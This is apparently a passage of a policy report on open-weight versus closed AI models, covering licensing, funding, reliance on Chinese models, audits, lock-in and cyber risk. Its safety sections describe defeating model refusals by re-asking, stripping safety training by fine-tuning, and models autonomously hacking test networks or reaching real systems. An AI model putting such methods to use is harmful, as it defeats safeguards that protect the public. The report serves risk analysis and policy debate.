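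These conditions give developers back some of the control they gave up by publishing the weights. Anyone could host DeepSeek's R1, so competition kept its price close to the cost of renting chips. Moonshot can charge each large host a fee, which the host will pass on, so the price of Kimi K3 can stay well above that cost. Moonshot could also refuse a host. A small firm that runs the model itself keeps more freedom. The letting-software firm wouldn't need an agreement to build Kimi K3 into its product, because the condition covers selling access to the model, not finished products that contain it.

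### What customers buy besides the weights

Taboga expects closed providers to keep much of their income even when comparable weights are free. Their customers also pay for things that don't come with the weights: a harness, tools such as web browsers and databases, a search system for current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and contractual promises about security and support.

Trust is the hardest of these to get by downloading a model. A hospital or bank needs a supplier that will document how it handles data and pay compensation if something goes wrong. Moonshot provides Kimi K3 "as is", without a warranty. Chinese law might also force Moonshot to share data with the intelligence services, which is a strong reason not to send confidential text to Moonshot's own service but a weaker reason not to run its weights on a machine in Frankfurt.

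Investors seem to have reasoned similarly. Between market close on 15 July and 17 July 2026, shares in Zhipu fell by 35% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, by 17%. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not yet gone public, fell by 2% and 5%. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also own large cloud and consumer businesses, lost about 1%. Taboga infers that Kimi K3 mainly threatened companies that sell little besides a model. But investors were also reacting to company results, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

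Taboga also cites Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after the launch of Kimi K3, but the pause began before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, when only Moonshot could run the model. The episode is therefore better evidence of the weakness of a small closed provider than of the limits of open weights, which let other companies add the missing capacity.

The same objection applies to much of the list. A closed developer has the advantage only if nobody else can supply the harness or the contract. A cloud company can host an open model and offer its usual guarantees, and harnesses are partly interchangeable. On Moonshot's own programming test, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 in the company's harness and 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to the model's documentation on Hugging Face. Z.ai also ran its GLM-5.3 tests in Claude Code. Like closed models, Kimi K3 must be given its earlier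 reasoning at every turn, but Moonshot returns that reasoning as readable text, which a customer can save, search and give to another model.

Taboga's argument is strongest for the many customers who want one company to put all the parts together. Fortune (2026) reports that only 6.1% of businesses that spend money on AI used services offering open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

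### The comparison with software in the 1990s

Taboga finds a precedent in open-source software, which became a serious commercial alternative in the 1990s. Makers of closed software feared that free programs would destroy their profits, yet both kinds have prospered. Taboga gives several reasons. Companies with skilled engineers wanted programs they could inspect and change, while most others preferred a finished product with technical support. Sellers of closed software moved into services such as databases and security. Free web-server software made it cheaper to build websites, and the new websites needed paid products. Closed-software companies also learned to profit from open source. Microsoft, for example, now offers Linux, once its rival, on its own cloud.

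Use of closed models kept growing while open models gained share. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so cheap models did not reduce the demand for chips. Google and OpenAI have published small open models alongside their closed ones. Amazon can profit from Ergo even if it earns nothing from the licence, because many customers will pay to run the model on its cloud.

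The comparison with open-source software fails when users need a much better version. Volunteers can keep an open-source program up to date by fixing it a few lines at a time, even after its original author leaves, but nobody can turn Kimi K3 into a much better model this way. Its successor needs a new training run costing many millions of dollars, so users of open weights still depend on a few companies to pay for it. Taboga acknowledges that open weights are corporate products released for strategic reasons, not the work of a volunteer community.

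### If the releases stop

A company that publishes weights to attract customers may stop once it has them. *Project Greenhouse (2026)*, which argues for fully open models, warns that an organisation that keeps adapting another developer's weights could reach a "dead end" if the releases stop. The organisation could continue training the last version, but without the original data and training methods it couldn't rebuild the model with different data or a new design.

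Meta has already partly retreated from open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and in 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. It has since released a version called Muse Spark Open, which scored 28 on Amazon's private software test, less than half of Ergo's score and behind the leading Chinese and European open models. Meta now uses a more generous licence than it did for Llama, but customers who want a strong open model have to use another company's.

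Safety concerns can also delay a release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay lasted only 11 days. A government or developer that judged a later model too dangerous could block its release permanently, and users of open weights would then fall further behind the closed models each month.

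### Reliance on Chinese developers

American companies have adopted Chinese open models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk. In their report, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

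A company that has downloaded Chinese weights depends on China less than a Claude customer depends on Anthropic, at least for its current service. If Beijing banned exports of AI models, the company would lose access only to later versions. Moving the model to an American data centre doesn't remove the separate danger of hidden faults in the weights. The chairs' estimate that removal would take years is hard to reconcile with the migrations described earlier, which took months, though removal might take longer for a large company that has built the models into dozens of products.

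The customer's own government could be the more immediate threat to its use of Chinese models. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Taboga reports that an American bill to stop federal agencies from buying AI from China and other adversaries had not passed by August 2026. In July, a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI laboratories, signed an open letter warning that broad restrictions would deny firms cheap models and weaken competition. Taboga recommends different rules for a remote Chinese service and for Chinese weights on a trusted local machine, since only the remote service sends customers' text to the developer.

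If Congress banned Kimi K3 outright, an American firm would still have its copy of the weights but could no longer lawfully use it. The firm could switch to Ergo, an American model, although the American government could restrict later versions of Ergo too.

### Who pays for the alternatives

Most Western open models depend on companies that expect to profit from other products or services. Amazon sells cloud services and designs its own chips. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models and sometimes their training data, sells more chips when more organisations run their own AI. It also led a $2 billion investment in the American start-up Reflection in October 2025. Europe's main developer, Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. These sponsors have reasons to keep paying for open models, but each could stop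 if its strategy changed. China's developers have similar commercial motives and also receive public support, such as investment from state funds and vouchers for computing time.

Public and charitable funders have less money but no product to protect. The Allen Institute for AI, founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, develops the fully open OLMo models. In August 2025, the project was promised $152 million over five years, $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. That is less than the $170 million that Taboga cites for the computing behind a single Meta model, Llama 3.1. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. The research programme behind it had more than 20 million Swiss francs and over 10 million chip-hours on a public supercomputer.

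| | OLMo 3 | Apertus | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
| Largest version | 32 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
| Memory at four bits per weight | 16 GB | 35 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Can outsiders examine the training data? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main funders | Allen's charity, US government, Nvidia | Swiss government | Investors and customers |

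The fully open models are far smaller and much less capable than Kimi K3. The Allen Institute reported that OLMo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as much text. The Apertus team reported that its model performed comparably to similar open-weight models on tests in many languages. Neither model competes with the frontier models of 2026 at programming or long agent tasks. Nvidia's more ambitious Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't either. It scored 4 on Amazon's private software test, compared with 65 for Ergo.

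Small models such as OLMo and Apertus still have practical advantages. Either would fit on a single accelerator, so a school or town council could run one without renting a cluster. A benefits office could use it to sort mail or draft simple letters, and researchers could check whether its training data contained their test questions. If the Allen Institute or the Swiss universities stopped development, another organisation would have the data and code to continue, though it would still need chips and money.

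## Whether central control makes AI safer

The main safety argument for keeping the most capable models closed is that nobody can take a downloaded model away from a criminal, just as nobody can take it away from a hospital that relies on it. The main argument against this is that a provider has less reason to be careful if its customers can't leave and outsiders can't inspect its models. Both arguments can be right, because the first concerns harm done by users and the second concerns harm done by providers.

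### Monitoring, correction and recall

If someone uses a hosted model to write software that steals passwords, the provider can spot the pattern in its logs, close the account and adjust its filters so that the same trick fails for everyone else. If the model itself proves too dangerous, the provider can withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within hours in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options.

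Downloaded copies of a model keep its training to refuse harmful requests, but that training is easy to defeat. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. A determined user can also retrain the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The attacker doesn't have to collect these examples, because the model will write them when prompted. One skilled team can then publish the altered weights for everyone else to use.

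Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, since retraining can't restore knowledge the model never had. But a user can still supply the missing facts through a search tool. Tse and colleagues work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Z.ai has an interest in defending open release, which makes their account of the weaknesses of open release more convincing.

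Central control has gaps too. Users find ways around filters, resellers hide who the real customer is, and a provider can't recall stolen weights. Developers also lose control of their own models. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

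### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the clearest recent evidence of what a developer would be releasing. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find. The figures in the table come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

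| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. The results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

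The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the public service. The results are a better guide to what an outsider who had the weights could do, since that person could remove the safeguards.

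AISI estimated in the summer that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If that lag held, an open-weight model as good at hacking as September's GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate can't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps. It regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. That time is most useful to defenders who can already use the closed models, so it matters whom a provider admits to programmes such as Project Glasswing.

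### What an open release adds

A dangerous ability in an open model does not by itself show that the release causes harm, since attackers may already have the same ability from another source. The *marginal risk* of a release is therefore

expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes everything attackers can already use, such as older open models, ordinary hacking tools and stolen accounts on closed services.

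Recent attacks offer evidence for both sides. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had, since September, seen attackers combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new abilities, so the open models had added little if judged by capability alone.

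But they had made attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat. In AISI's price comparison, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore make about 12 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, though, and extra attempts are of little use if they all stall at the same step.

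Defenders can use open models too, and can run them on their own machines during an attack. A full account of marginal risk would subtract the harm that defenders prevent with these models, though at present this probably doesn't offset what attackers gain. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers would benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough to use freely.

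Applying the test to one release at a time can also mislead. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 5% over the previous level, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend. They would require the most testing, including an outside audit, for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, and much less for a model well below the frontier.

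*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the size of the extra risk from open weights as unresolved. The risk probably varies a great deal between models. A new open model that resembles last year's gives attackers little they don't already have. Publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra today would give them capabilities they can otherwise get only by stealing the model or defeating its safeguards. The hardware needed to run such a model would exclude many individuals, but not a well-funded criminal group or a hostile state.

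### A model of lock-in and oversight

A provider's power to monitor and correct a model makes people safer only if the provider uses it well. Customers, researchers and regulators are supposed to make sure it does, but they may all depend on the provider for access or evidence. Marciniak notes that universities without large computing budgets often can't test a developer's claims about its best models.

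Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turn this concern into a mathematical model with a vendor, a deployer and a regulator. In the earlier example, the vendor is the AI provider and the deployer is the letting-software firm. Suppose the harm is a letter that wrongly tells a tenant to pay for a repair. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how far outsiders can check its system (auditability, t) and how much work to put into preventing harm (mitigation, e).
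2. The firm sees both choices, adopts the system and decides how closely to check the letters (monitoring, m).
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − e, where θ is the risk if the provider does nothing.
4. Auditability and monitoring make it more likely that usable evidence of the harm exists. If it does, the regulator penalises the provider and the firm can seek compensation.

Lock-in matters at the last step. A firm that could leave freely would recover a share δ of its loss when it had evidence. A firm with switching cost s recovers only

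δ ÷ (1 + s)

Here s is an index, not a sum of money. If δ is 1, the firm recovers half its loss at s = 1 but only a tenth at s = 9, because its threat to leave becomes less believable as s rises. Evidence is then worth less to the firm, so it checks fewer letters. The provider therefore faces less risk of a penalty, so it does less to prevent harm.

The provider also has no reason to make its system easier to check than customers' purchasing rules require, because doing so would cost money and expose it to more penalties. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*, in which the provider meets every visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

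In their worked example, θ is 0.6, the required auditability is 0.2 and the other constants are 1. The firm checks letters until the cost of further checking equals the compensation it would add, which gives

m = (0.6 − e) × 1 ÷ (1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m)

The provider prevents harm until further work costs as much as the penalties it would avoid:

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + m) + Δ

Mitigation stops at 0.6, when no risk remains. Δ is the strength of independent audits, which produce evidence without the firm's help or the provider's permission. Solving the two equations together gives the results below. Burnat and Davidson calculated the first, second and fourth rows, and the other two follow from the same equations.

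| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Low lock-in, no audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Free switching, no audits | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Low lock-in, strong audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High lock-in, weaker audits | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Making it easier to switch providers reduces expected harm from 0.37 to 0.27. Even free switching leaves it at 0.21, because the firm still pays for its own checks and stops checking when it is no longer worth the cost.

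Audits raise mitigation even when customers can't leave, because the switching cost appears only in the firm's equation, while the audits appear directly in the provider's. If the firm checked nothing, the provider would still choose mitigation of 0.18 + Δ. An audit strength of Δ = 0.42 is therefore enough to bring mitigation to 0.6, however high the switching cost s is.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data. Harm falls to zero partly because the example assumes that complete prevention is possible and worth its cost. The model has only one provider and leaves out deliberate misuse, so it can't be used to compare the harm of lock-in with the danger of released weights. Burnat and Davidson warn that real audits can become a formality, especially if the auditor depends on the company it examines. In that case Δ would be close to zero.

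In the model, a closed provider with locked-in customers does as well as any other if the audits are strong, which gives some support to the case for central control. Supporters of open weights can reply that strong audits require more than API access. Burnat and Davidson cite research by Stephen Casper and colleagues which found that rigorous audits require access to the weights, training data and test records. Publishing the weights would give everyone access to them, but not to the training data or test records.

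### When many institutions share one model

Even a well-run provider can cause a problem if too many institutions use its model for the same decision. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each firm used before.

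Suppose three people apply for jobs at two firms, and only one of the three is good. The firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm's own assessor ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. A shared AI model does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. If both firms use the model, they hire the top two applicants on the same list, so the good applicant gets a job 85% of the time.

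With separate assessors, the first firm hires the good applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's assessor independently evaluates the two remaining applicants and picks the good one 72.5% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires the good applicant 89% of the time. But each firm improves its own chances by using the model, whatever the other firm does, so both will probably adopt it.

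Rejected applicants have more to lose from shared errors than the firms do. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, one applicant in a thousand is wrongly refused by all three, compared with one in ten if their errors are identical. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measured this effect by comparing how often every system failed the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. The study used standard research datasets, so it doesn't measure how often today's employers or lenders make the same mistakes.

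One argument for hosted models is that a provider can repair a shared fault for all its customers at once. Users of an open-weight model each have to install the repair, and some never will. But a provider can also send a faulty update to everyone at once. Open weights do not remove the problem of shared errors either, because many applications may rely on the same few open models, as Tse and colleagues point out. Using models with different origins helps more, whether they are open or closed.

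### Who decides what models say

Some errors are deliberate. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods developers use to make models safe can also serve censorship and propaganda. A developer can remove a subject from the training data, train the model to avoid it, or add hidden instructions and filters when the model runs. These techniques can suppress both bomb-making instructions and information about a massacre.

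Their best-documented examples come from China, whose rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". The internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from xAI's Grok that he disagreed with, and changes to the model's hidden instructions apparently shifted its politics. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to give antisemitic answers and praise Hitler.

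Such a change can reach millions of people at once. Ball and Hackemann cite a six-country survey in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, and the main use was looking for information. Their evidence shows that companies and governments have changed what models say, but it doesn't measure how much those changes affected people's beliefs.

Ball and Hackemann only partly accept the argument that the danger is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor can simply ban foreign models and democracies have courts to restrain abuse. American constitutional law would probably stop the government from dictating a model's opinions, but it might protect a private company that slants its own model.

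Several of the censored Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, are open-weight, so publishing weights doesn't guarantee uncensored answers, but it does let users undo some of the censorship. A downloaded copy comes without the host's output filters, and users can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025. Retraining is harder if the developer removed the facts from the original training data, because someone has to put them back. Users can also easily remove safety training by retraining, so a developer can't publish weights that let them remove censorship but not safety training.

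Ball and Hackemann want developers to keep making models safe. They propose independent audits, public tests for political bias and suppressed information, and competition among models with different outlooks. Rival closed models could provide some of that variety. A user who distrusts Grok can ask Claude, though the same government could pressure both developers.

### Arrangements between closed and open

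A staged release is a middle option between keeping a model permanently closed and letting the public download it immediately. The developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before each one. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, first to selected security partners for testing, then through an API, and finally by publishing the weights. The developer can reverse every step except publishing the weights, so the delay is useful only if the developer is willing to cancel the release. Z.ai's 11-day delay left little time to find subtle faults.

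Another option is to give approved researchers deeper access than ordinary customers have. If the developer sends them copies of the weights, each copy might leak. If 100 approved organisations each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Researchers could instead run their experiments on the developer's machines, with permission to examine the model's internal calculations. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the developer can see their work and end their access. Burnat and Davidson point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, as a possible legal model.

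Independent audits leave the weights with the developer. AISI's work on Zero Energy shows that outsiders can test a closed model thoroughly. AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model with the safeguards off. The EU's AI Act goes further by giving the European Commission's AI Office the power to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models itself. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, such evaluations raise Δ, while documents that the provider writes and controls mostly affect t. No audit gives customers a copy of the model, so audits would not help them if the provider withdrew it.

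Developers could also publish the weights of older closed models, as xAI did with Grok 2 in August 2025, after it had moved on to Grok 4. They could use the marginal-risk test to choose the date, waiting until an open model already has the same dangerous abilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks and outperformed it on narrower hacking tasks. Publishing Opus 4.5 after June would probably have added little to attackers' hacking ability. But AISI tested only cybersecurity, so a developer would need similar comparisons in biology and other dangerous fields. It would also have to test what the model could do after skilled users retrained it, since that may exceed what it did as a hosted service.

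Publishing retired models would let researchers repeat experiments on them and let attached users keep the version they liked. It would do less for a bank that needs the latest model to find flaws in its software. The developer would reveal design secrets and might lose sales of its cheaper current models. A rule of publishing a model only once an open model has caught up works only while someone else keeps publishing strong ones. If every developer adopted it, each would be waiting for another to go first. A fixed delay, such as two years after launch, would avoid that problem, but the developer would still need the power to postpone publication if the model remained unusually dangerous.
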